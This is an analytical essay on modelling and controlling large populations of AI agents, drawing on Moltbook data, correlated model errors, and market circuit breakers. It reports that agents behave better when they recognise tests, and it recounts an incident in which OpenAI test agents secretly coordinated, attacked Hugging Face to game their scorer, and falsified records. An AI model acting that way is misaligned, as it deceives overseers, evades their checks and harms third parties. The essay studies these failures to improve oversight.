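Upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments on Reddit, but on Moltbook they grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for downvotes, post age and author popularity, and they don't know its cause.

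The discussions on Moltbook also have an unusual structure. For a given number of comments, the longest chain of replies (length) tends to be shorter when there are more comments at one level (width), and this relation is nearly the same for human and AI discussions. One process that would produce it makes both length and width grow tenfold when a discussion has 100 times as many comments. On Moltbook, length instead grows by a factor of about 1.6 and width by about 160. Agents mostly reply to the original post, and the longest chain typically has only three comments. This pattern could not have been inferred from the relation between length and width alone.

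Some early patterns didn't last. The number of comments per post followed a clean power law in the first weeks, but over eight months another distribution fitted better. Meanwhile, the number of agents active each week fell from about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. But comments on a post tailed off over time in much the same way for posts from seven different months.

It's also unclear how much of this activity came from independent AI agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an account was autonomous. De Marzo and colleagues removed spam, which made up about half of the stored comments. They argue that there is too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. The volume makes it unlikely that people typed most of the comments, but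 simple scripts could have posted many of them.

Even if every author were an AI agent, we could infer little about them from heavy tails. Suppose two posts have one comment each, and every new comment goes to one of them with probability proportional to the comments it already has. When the two posts have 100 comments in total, the chance that one of them has at least 90 is about 20%. If a coin toss decided where each new comment went, this would almost never happen. A feed that shows popular posts first can produce such inequality whether its users are people, language models or scripts. De Marzo and colleagues themselves attribute the patterns to agents that follow majorities and prefer popular content.

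They also warn that misinformation on Moltbook could persist indefinitely, but this warning relies on a result about disease in scale-free networks that holds only when the network is infinitely large.

### What the measurements replaced

De Marzo and colleagues conclude from Moltbook that the tools of complexity science can characterize the collective behaviour of AI agents that "remain black boxes". This is true for describing patterns, but to make successful predictions in the laboratory, researchers first had to measure how individual agents respond. Flint and colleagues tabulated every possible memory, De Nobili made about a billion queries, and El and colleagues fitted their couplings to agents' recorded changes of opinion. None of them had to examine the inside of a neural network, so in that sense measured response rules replaced knowledge of internal mechanisms.

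Macro-level theories replaced an understanding of individual algorithms for one language model and one kind of prompt at a time. The formulas carried over from one model to another much better than the numbers in them did. Those numbers determined whether a group settled on "her" or "his", and whether its members moved towards or away from their opponents.

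## Which assumptions of macro-level theories do AI systems break?

Researchers have tested populations of AI agents in conditions that favour macro-level theories. They chose the language models, kept them the same throughout each experiment and wrote every prompt. Outside the laboratory, companies update the models, owners write the prompts, and agents may interact in ways nobody planned. These differences matter because the macro-level theories that work in physics assume that a system has many nearly independent parts, none of them dominant, that follow fixed rules and don't react to the theory.

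### Independence

If *N* parts each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

(σ²/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

Independent parts would give σ²/*N*, so the group fluctuates like a smaller group of

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent parts. With *r* = 0.1, 1,000 agents average out like about 10. A million agents do no better, because *N*<sub>eff</sub> can't exceed 1/*r*. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of language models that judge other models' answers.

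Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a comparison of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that agents may become less independent as models improve.

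In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

Three other studies let us estimate the effective number directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly.

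| Study | Agents | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 different models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 agents, all on different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 agents, all on one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The obvious ways to reduce the errors that models share do little. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents debate for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Kohli found that even choosing one model from each family didn't help, and that asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly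 more correlated.

However, these studies measure how well a group finds the truth, and a macro-level theory only has to predict what the group will do. Suppose the true value is 100 and a model's answers centre on 1,000. Adding copies of the model never brings the average closer to 100, but a forecaster who has questioned a few copies can predict an average of about 1,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, for any given question, agents running the same model deviated from the model's typical answer almost independently of one another. So the forecaster's prediction becomes more reliable as the number of agents grows.

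This reply seems right, but the theory then depends on measuring the typical answer to every question that matters. In a situation nobody has tested, the forecaster may be wrong about all the agents at once.

Shared judgements can also change outcomes that depend on more than an average. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the agreement is not all error, but a theory that assumed independent firms would greatly underestimate how many people get no interviews.

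### No dominant part

Averaging can fail even if every part is independent. In 2011 the economist Xavier Gabaix showed why shocks to individual firms don't cancel out in a national economy. If firm *i* produces a share *s*<sub>i</sub> of total output, and each firm's output fluctuates independently with standard deviation σ, the total fluctuates by

σ × √(Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>²).

If σ is 10%, total output fluctuates by 0.01% with a million equal firms and by 5.5% with four firms that have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

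Real economies have millions of firms, but a few are enormous. Gabaix showed that with realistic firm sizes, economy-wide fluctuations shrink roughly in proportion to 1/ln *N*, where *N* is the number of firms, instead of 1/√*N*. Going from 1,000 firms to a million therefore halves the fluctuations, whereas with independent firms of equal size it would reduce them by a factor of about 32. He estimated that shocks to the 100 largest American firms explained about a third of the variation in US growth.

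For AI agents, language models and their providers correspond to the large firms. Suppose a million shopping agents run on four models, with the same shares as the four firms. If an update typically changes what a model's agents spend by 10%, total spending moves by about 5.5% when all four models are updated, even if the updates are unrelated. Total spending varies as much as it would if the agents were split into about 3.3 equal, independent parts. These shares are invented, and real ones will differ between markets, but adding more agents on the same four models wouldn't make the total any steadier.

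A small number of large parts is also easier to study. An analyst can measure how agents on each of the four models respond, weight the results by each model's share, and average over the remaining differences between agents. She can do this without knowing how each network works, but she needs to know which model each agent runs on, which the agent's owner may not disclose. To forecast beyond the next update, she also needs to know what each company plans to change.

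### Fixed rules

GPT-4 led an index of AI capabilities for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to a 2026 count by Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, 17 models led it between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. At that rate, the lead would change about five times over the eight months of the Moltbook record.

The count exaggerates how quickly populations of agents change. Many owners don't switch every time a slightly better model appears, and some of the leads were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. But when an owner does switch models, the agent can respond differently to the same situation.

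In De Nobili's grids of agents, the effect of randomness depended on the model. When he raised the randomness setting to 1 or more, agents on Llama 3.1 8B went from nearly full agreement to only a modest majority. Agents on Mistral 7B reached nearly full agreement at every setting he tried, including 3.2. A rule learned from the Llama grid, that more randomness breaks up a consensus, would therefore have failed after a switch to Mistral. A model's output can also vary with the machine it runs on, so De Nobili ran all his main experiments on identical hardware.

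A model can change without getting a new name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to.

Small changes to a prompt can matter too. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had 20 Llama 2 agents discuss free markets and compared them with a standard model of how opinions spread. In one setting, rewording the question used to turn an agent's post into a score, without changing its meaning, raised the share of opinions on the wrong side from 11.8% to 44.0%. In another setting, the same change raised it only from 15.5% to 18.4%, and results varied a lot between runs. The rewording may have changed the measurement of the agents' opinions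 more than the opinions themselves, which is a different but also serious problem for anyone who wants to measure response rules. Llama 2 is also old, and newer models may be less sensitive.

The best reply is that, as in physics, a macro-level theory can still work when the rules change, if the system settles faster than the rules do. A group of agents can exchange eight rounds of messages in minutes, while a model may stay in use for weeks. Remeasuring also takes little effort by the standards of social science. Asking 200 times about each of the 1,365 possible memories in Flint and colleagues' naming game would take 273,000 short questions for one model and one pair of words, which a computer can ask and record automatically. A platform could require notice of updates and repeat the measurements before allowing the new version.

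This repair works for short discussions with few possible inputs. It is less useful for reputations, prices or social norms that build up over months, because the agents may switch to a new model before they settle. The platform would then also need to know how agents on the new model respond to a history that agents on the old one created.

### No reaction to the observer

Language models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so a measurement can be misleading even if nobody uses it for policy. This differs from the Lucas critique, where the problem arises when the measurement is used for policy.

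Suppose agents break a platform's rules in 10% of cases, but always obey them when they recognise a test. If they recognise 90% of the platform's tests, they will break the rules in only 1% of tests. Running a million tests would make this figure very precise, but it would still be too low by a factor of ten.

People also behave better when they know someone is watching, and researchers can often get around this by observing them in ordinary life. A platform can do the same with AI agents by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with records of normal use. This takes more work than asking artificial questions, and it can't cover situations that haven't occurred outside a test. A more capable model may also detect smaller differences between a test and real use.

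If researchers could find what happens inside a network when it recognises a test, they might be able to discard the affected results or correct for them. More measurements of the same kind can't replace this study of internal mechanisms. The measured rule and the rule in normal use are both patterns of behaviour, but if a model recognises every test, researchers would see only the measured rule.

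### The Hugging Face incident

Theories built on averages describe ordinary events better than rare ones. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI allowed three researchers to investigate, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, those 700 were 3.5% of the total, so the average agent's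 behaviour would have been a poor guide to what happened.

The counts show how large the attack was and when it peaked, but not what the agents were trying to achieve. For that, the investigators analysed about 1,300 individual transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted to fool the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal the answers.

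How best to prevent a repeat depends on the agents' motive, which can't be determined from a count of participants. Many of the agents were trying to get a passing score on an impossible task, so removing such tasks might do more than guarding the answers better. Better guarding might have been enough if the agents had mainly wanted the answers.

After reading a published paper about the test, the agents also concluded that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, and they acted accordingly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included this check. A theorist who measured how agents respond to the actual scoring rules would have missed this reaction, because the agents were responding to their own beliefs about the rules.

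The assumption that agents are independent also failed. OpenAI had designed them that way, but they became connected on their own. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a theory that assumes each agent maximises its own score would not predict.

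More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours and about 1,200 within days, but many of the later arrivals came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. A forecaster who fitted an epidemic model to the totals would have mistaken some of these launches for contagion. Many agents then stopped early on 12 July, which would have looked like the epidemic burning out, though the investigators don't know why they stopped.

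Aggregate measures could still have given a warning. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so any count above zero was a sign of trouble, whatever the agents' motives.

The individual records also had weaknesses. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted. The conclusion about motives is therefore plausible but not certain, though the investigators would have had little basis for any conclusion without the individual records.

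### Are people any different?

People's behaviour is also adaptive, strategic and correlated, and macro-level theories have had some success in describing it. Epidemic models that include behavioural feedback are one example, so these features do not rule out macro-level theories altogether.

People are also correlated with one another, though less than AI agents are. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, which implies a correlation between about 0.08 and 0.16. The nine language models had correlations between 0.33 and 0.39 on the same three sets of questions. With these correlations, averaging over a thousand people would be like averaging over 6 to 12 independent people, and averaging over a thousand models would be like averaging over about three independent ones. The comparison is rough, because Kohli simulated the human panels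 from pooled answers and the majority human answer determined which answer counted as correct, but it suggests that the benefit of averaging over people also has a low limit.

Concentration is also a difference of degree between AI systems and people, since some human traders and employers are very large and many people follow the same news. People, like language models, behave differently when observed, though it is unclear which group does so more.

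Human populations usually change gradually because people learn at different speeds, but a single update can change many AI agents at once. If 2% of human traders adopt a new strategy each week, a forecaster can see the total start to drift and adjust the forecast. But if an update changes 40% of trading agents on a Tuesday, Monday's data contain no sign of it. Even a perfect theory of how the agents learn wouldn't predict this, because an update can change them without any new experience.

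AI agents also have an advantage over human traders because they can be copied. A company can test copies of its agents before an update or a policy change, but nobody can test next year's human traders in advance. Such trials could offset much of the damage that shared errors, large providers and frequent updates do to macro-level theories, provided that the company shares the results and the copies don't recognise the trial.

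## Can a system be controlled from aggregate measurements alone?

A system can be hard to explain and still easy to control. A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C without a theory of molecules or any information about why the temperature changed. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. Engineers call this feedback control. Similarly, a count of messages could have triggered an alarm in the Hugging Face incident without explaining why the agents attacked.

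### Two limits of feedback

Let *x* be a system's deviation from its target, and suppose it doubles every second if nobody intervenes. Each second, a controller measures the deviation and applies a correction *K* times as large. The next deviation is then

new *x* = (2 − *K*) × *x*.

If *K* is 1.5, the deviation halves every second. Any *K* between 1 and 3 eventually removes it, so the controller's designer needs only a rough estimate of how fast the deviation grows. The designer must also know whether the control action raises or lowers the measured quantity, since a thermostat that turned on the heating in a hot room would make it hotter.

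The correction also has to arrive before the deviation has grown too much. If the response takes ten seconds, the deviation is by then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times larger. Even a delay of one second can be fatal. If the controller acts on the previous second's measurement, then

new *x* = 2*x* − *K* × (previous *x*),

and no fixed *K* works. Below 1, the correction is too weak to stop the growth. Above 1, it produces swings that keep getting larger, and at exactly 1 it never removes the deviation. But if the deviation grew by only 50% a second, any *K* between 0.5 and 1 would work despite the delay. Someone who can't react faster can therefore try to slow the deviation down.

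The other limit is that the measured aggregate must keep tracking what matters. A thermostat in the hall can hold the hall at 20°C while the bedrooms stay cold. People may also manipulate the measurement, as Goodhart's law suggests.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). In a passage that TraderPlanet reproduces, they note that the main indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon before falling another 5–6% within minutes.

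The trouble began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This program was a simple controller, and volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If this raises volume from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 1,800 a minute instead of 900, although no new buyers have arrived.

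By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, traders building up lasting positions had sold a net 80,000 contracts and bought only 50,000. Traders who buy and resell within the day couldn't fill this gap, because they never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Most of the remainder went to traders who probably sold shares at the same time to balance their purchases, which spread the fall to the stock market.

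At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, because stop orders could have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent. A stop order here is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction. Prices stabilised and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

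Individual stocks had no such pause, and some kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

### Stopping the crash and explaining it

The exchange stopped the deviation from growing by pausing trading, so it didn't need to know whose programs were selling or why, or to act faster than they did. The regulators' staff wrote, in an extract reposted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset.

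CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The timing supports this, but a single event can't rule out that prices were about to turn anyway. The pause also relied on the assumption that enough traders would return with buy orders once they had time to think. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee said that five seconds might be too short after major news.

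Explaining the crash took far more information. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade over four days, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how long they held their positions. The 16 accounts they classified as high-frequency traders handled about a third of all trading in the three days before the crash.

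The relation between price changes and high-frequency traders' purchases and sales was the same during the crash as on the previous days. Yet shortly before the pause, these traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell much further. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. A regulator watching for a change in how these traders responded to prices would have seen nothing unusual, even though the same behavior had different consequences in a market with few buyers.

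Kirilenko and colleagues did not need the traders' code either. The records they used show what each account did, which is closer to a response rule than to an internal mechanism. The exchange could halt the fall without these records, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict high-frequency trading would want them.

### Price limits for individual stocks

After the crash, US exchanges introduced a five-minute halt for any stock that moved by 10% within five minutes. Moise (2023) recounts in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* that the rule caused too many halts in large stocks, some of them triggered by erroneous trades. Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced the rule with a system called limit up-limit down.

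The newer system calculates a reference price, usually the average over the past five minutes, and forbids trades too far from it. For most large stocks the limit is 5% in either direction, so a stock with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to clear the order. If they don't, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

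The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the exchanges' LULD Plan Operating Committee lists 97,195 of these 15-second warnings. Only 10,763 pauses followed, so about nine in ten warnings ended without one. The committee sees no need to adjust the limits, but counts of warnings and pauses can't show what would have happened without the system.

Hughes, Ritter and Zhang provide better evidence in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*. They found that large, short-lived price swings were less frequent under the system than before stocks had any limits. Whether the system also did better than the 10% rule depended on their method. But comparisons between periods are hard to interpret because markets can become calmer for other reasons.

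The choice of measurement greatly affected how often trading paused. A later amendment changed how the system sets a stock's first reference price when the stock doesn't trade in the opening auction. Hughes reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then became more than 75% less frequent. A poor reference price, rather than a real disturbance, had probably caused many of the earlier pauses.

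The system also can't detect why a price is moving. Its designers intended the 15 seconds to deal with brief shortages of buyers or sellers, and the five-minute pause to help the market adjust to news. Moise studied the turbulent first four months of 2020 and found that prices reversed after about three-quarters of pauses, which suggests that shortages caused most of them. A shortage may be a good reason to stop trading, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

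But trading was more expensive in stocks that paused than in stocks that nearly did, even after Moise allowed for volatility and volume. Pauses in S&P 500 stocks also coincided with larger jumps in the price of a fund that holds them all and keeps trading when some of them stop. About 70% of this association disappeared when she allowed for expected market volatility. The rest might mean that pauses stabilize individual stocks but make the fund slightly less stable.

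### Do limits attract prices?

Traders who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. It resembles the Lucas critique because the control changes the behaviour it was designed for.

The evidence conflicts on whether circuit breakers and price limits draw prices toward their thresholds, which is known as the magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers in Times of High-Frequency Trading?* examined 3,271 interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, whether or not the exchange disclosed it. Kim, Liu and Yang (2013), in *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness*, also found no magnet effect from price limits on Chinese stocks, and found that the limits reduced temporary volatility. But *The magnet effect of circuit breakers* reports a magnet effect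 from China's market-wide trading halts.

*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines nine market-wide halts in six countries in March 2020. Returns accelerated before the limits were reached, though most markets were more stable afterwards. Acceleration alone is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because studies like this one select moves that were strong enough to reach a limit, and some of those would have accelerated without one. A convincing test would compare similar price falls with and without a nearby limit.

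### Rules for the whole financial system

Macroprudential regulation applies a similar idea to trading pauses, but over years instead of seconds or minutes. It sets rules to protect the financial system as a whole instead of each bank separately. Haldane and May (2011) made an influential case for it after the 2008 financial crisis in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, which drew on models of food webs and epidemics.

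One of their examples shows why making each bank safer can endanger the system. There are *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset, and a bank that holds only one kind fails with probability ε. If each bank holds a different kind, the probability that all of them fail is ε^*N*. If every bank instead spreads its money equally over all the assets, they all fail together, with probability

*N*^*N* ε^*N* / *N*!.

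With five banks and ε = 0.1:

| | A given bank fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every bank holds the same mixture | 1 in 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

A regulator who inspected the banks one at a time would see each become 384 times safer, even though the chance of the whole banking system collapsing had risen 26-fold. The average failure rate is therefore the wrong aggregate to watch if the main worry is a collapse of the whole system.

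Haldane and May recommend that regulators encourage banks to differ in what they own and how they manage risk. They also suggest dividing the system into compartments so that failures can't spread throughout it. Banks whose failure would do the most damage should hold more capital to absorb losses, much as health officials concentrate on people who infect many others. Regulators could also raise capital requirements in booms and lower them in recessions. This last rule works like a thermostat, and a regulator that reacts slowly can operate it because booms usually build over years.

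Some of these rules need more than aggregates. To find the most dangerous banks, a regulator needs to know how large each bank is and who has lent to whom, but not how each bank makes its decisions.

In the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* that small changes in such models can turn a stable system into an unstable one. He pointed out that the participants and connections in real markets change very quickly, and he wanted rigorous tests against financial data before anyone based policy on the models. In a companion reply, the economist Thomas Lux wrote that regulators had ignored interactions between banks for too long, and that structural similarities with other networks should be taken seriously. But he also called for measurements of the real network and research on how banks choose their connections.

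Haldane and May's own paper illustrates Johnson's point. If a failed bank owes a total of 12 to two others, each loses 6, and both fail if they have capital of 5. If it owes that to three others, each loses 4 and all survive. More connections therefore make the system safer against bad loans. But if banks respond to trouble by refusing to lend to each other, the shortage of cash can spread from bank to bank without weakening. So the models don't settle whether regulators should want more connections. The case for more capital is stronger, since it limits both the first failure and its spread, but the models can't determine how much is enough.

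### Pauses, limits and diversity for AI agents

A platform could use similar tools on AI agents. It could pause them when an aggregate measurement changes too quickly, limit each agent's activity, or require a mix of language models.

An automatic pause would often be fast enough. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' message board took days to reach its full size. Pausing every channel is harder. The board was an unintended channel, so a pause in the official ones would have missed it. All E-mini trades went through one exchange, which could stop them all, but agents with internet access may be able to continue elsewhere. Similarly, the pause in futures in 2010 did not stop the fall in individual stocks.

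Activity limits would give a slow controller more time. If agents recruit each other by sending messages, and a limit halves how often they can send them, a process that doubled every second would take two seconds to double. After ten seconds it would have grown 32-fold instead of 1,024-fold. The platform can enforce the limit without knowing what the messages say, but it needs to know who controls the agents, because an owner can get around a limit per account by opening more accounts.

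A diversity requirement is harder to design. A cap on each model's share of the agents would reduce the damage from a single bad update, but it would do less about errors that models from different companies share. A regulator who counted companies could judge a population diverse even if its agents would all fail together, like the five banks with the same mixture of assets. To detect this, she would have to test how similarly the agents respond, which takes more than aggregate measurements.

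Trading pauses and price limits have been used in real markets for years, while Haldane and May's argument for diversity rests mainly on simplified models. Applying any of these tools to AI agents relies on analogy, so Johnson's objection applies here too. But a platform can more easily run the tests he asked for than a bank regulator can, because it can give copies of the same population different limits. It could also tell only some of the copies where the limits are, to see whether agents rush to act before a pause or learn to stay just below the threshold.
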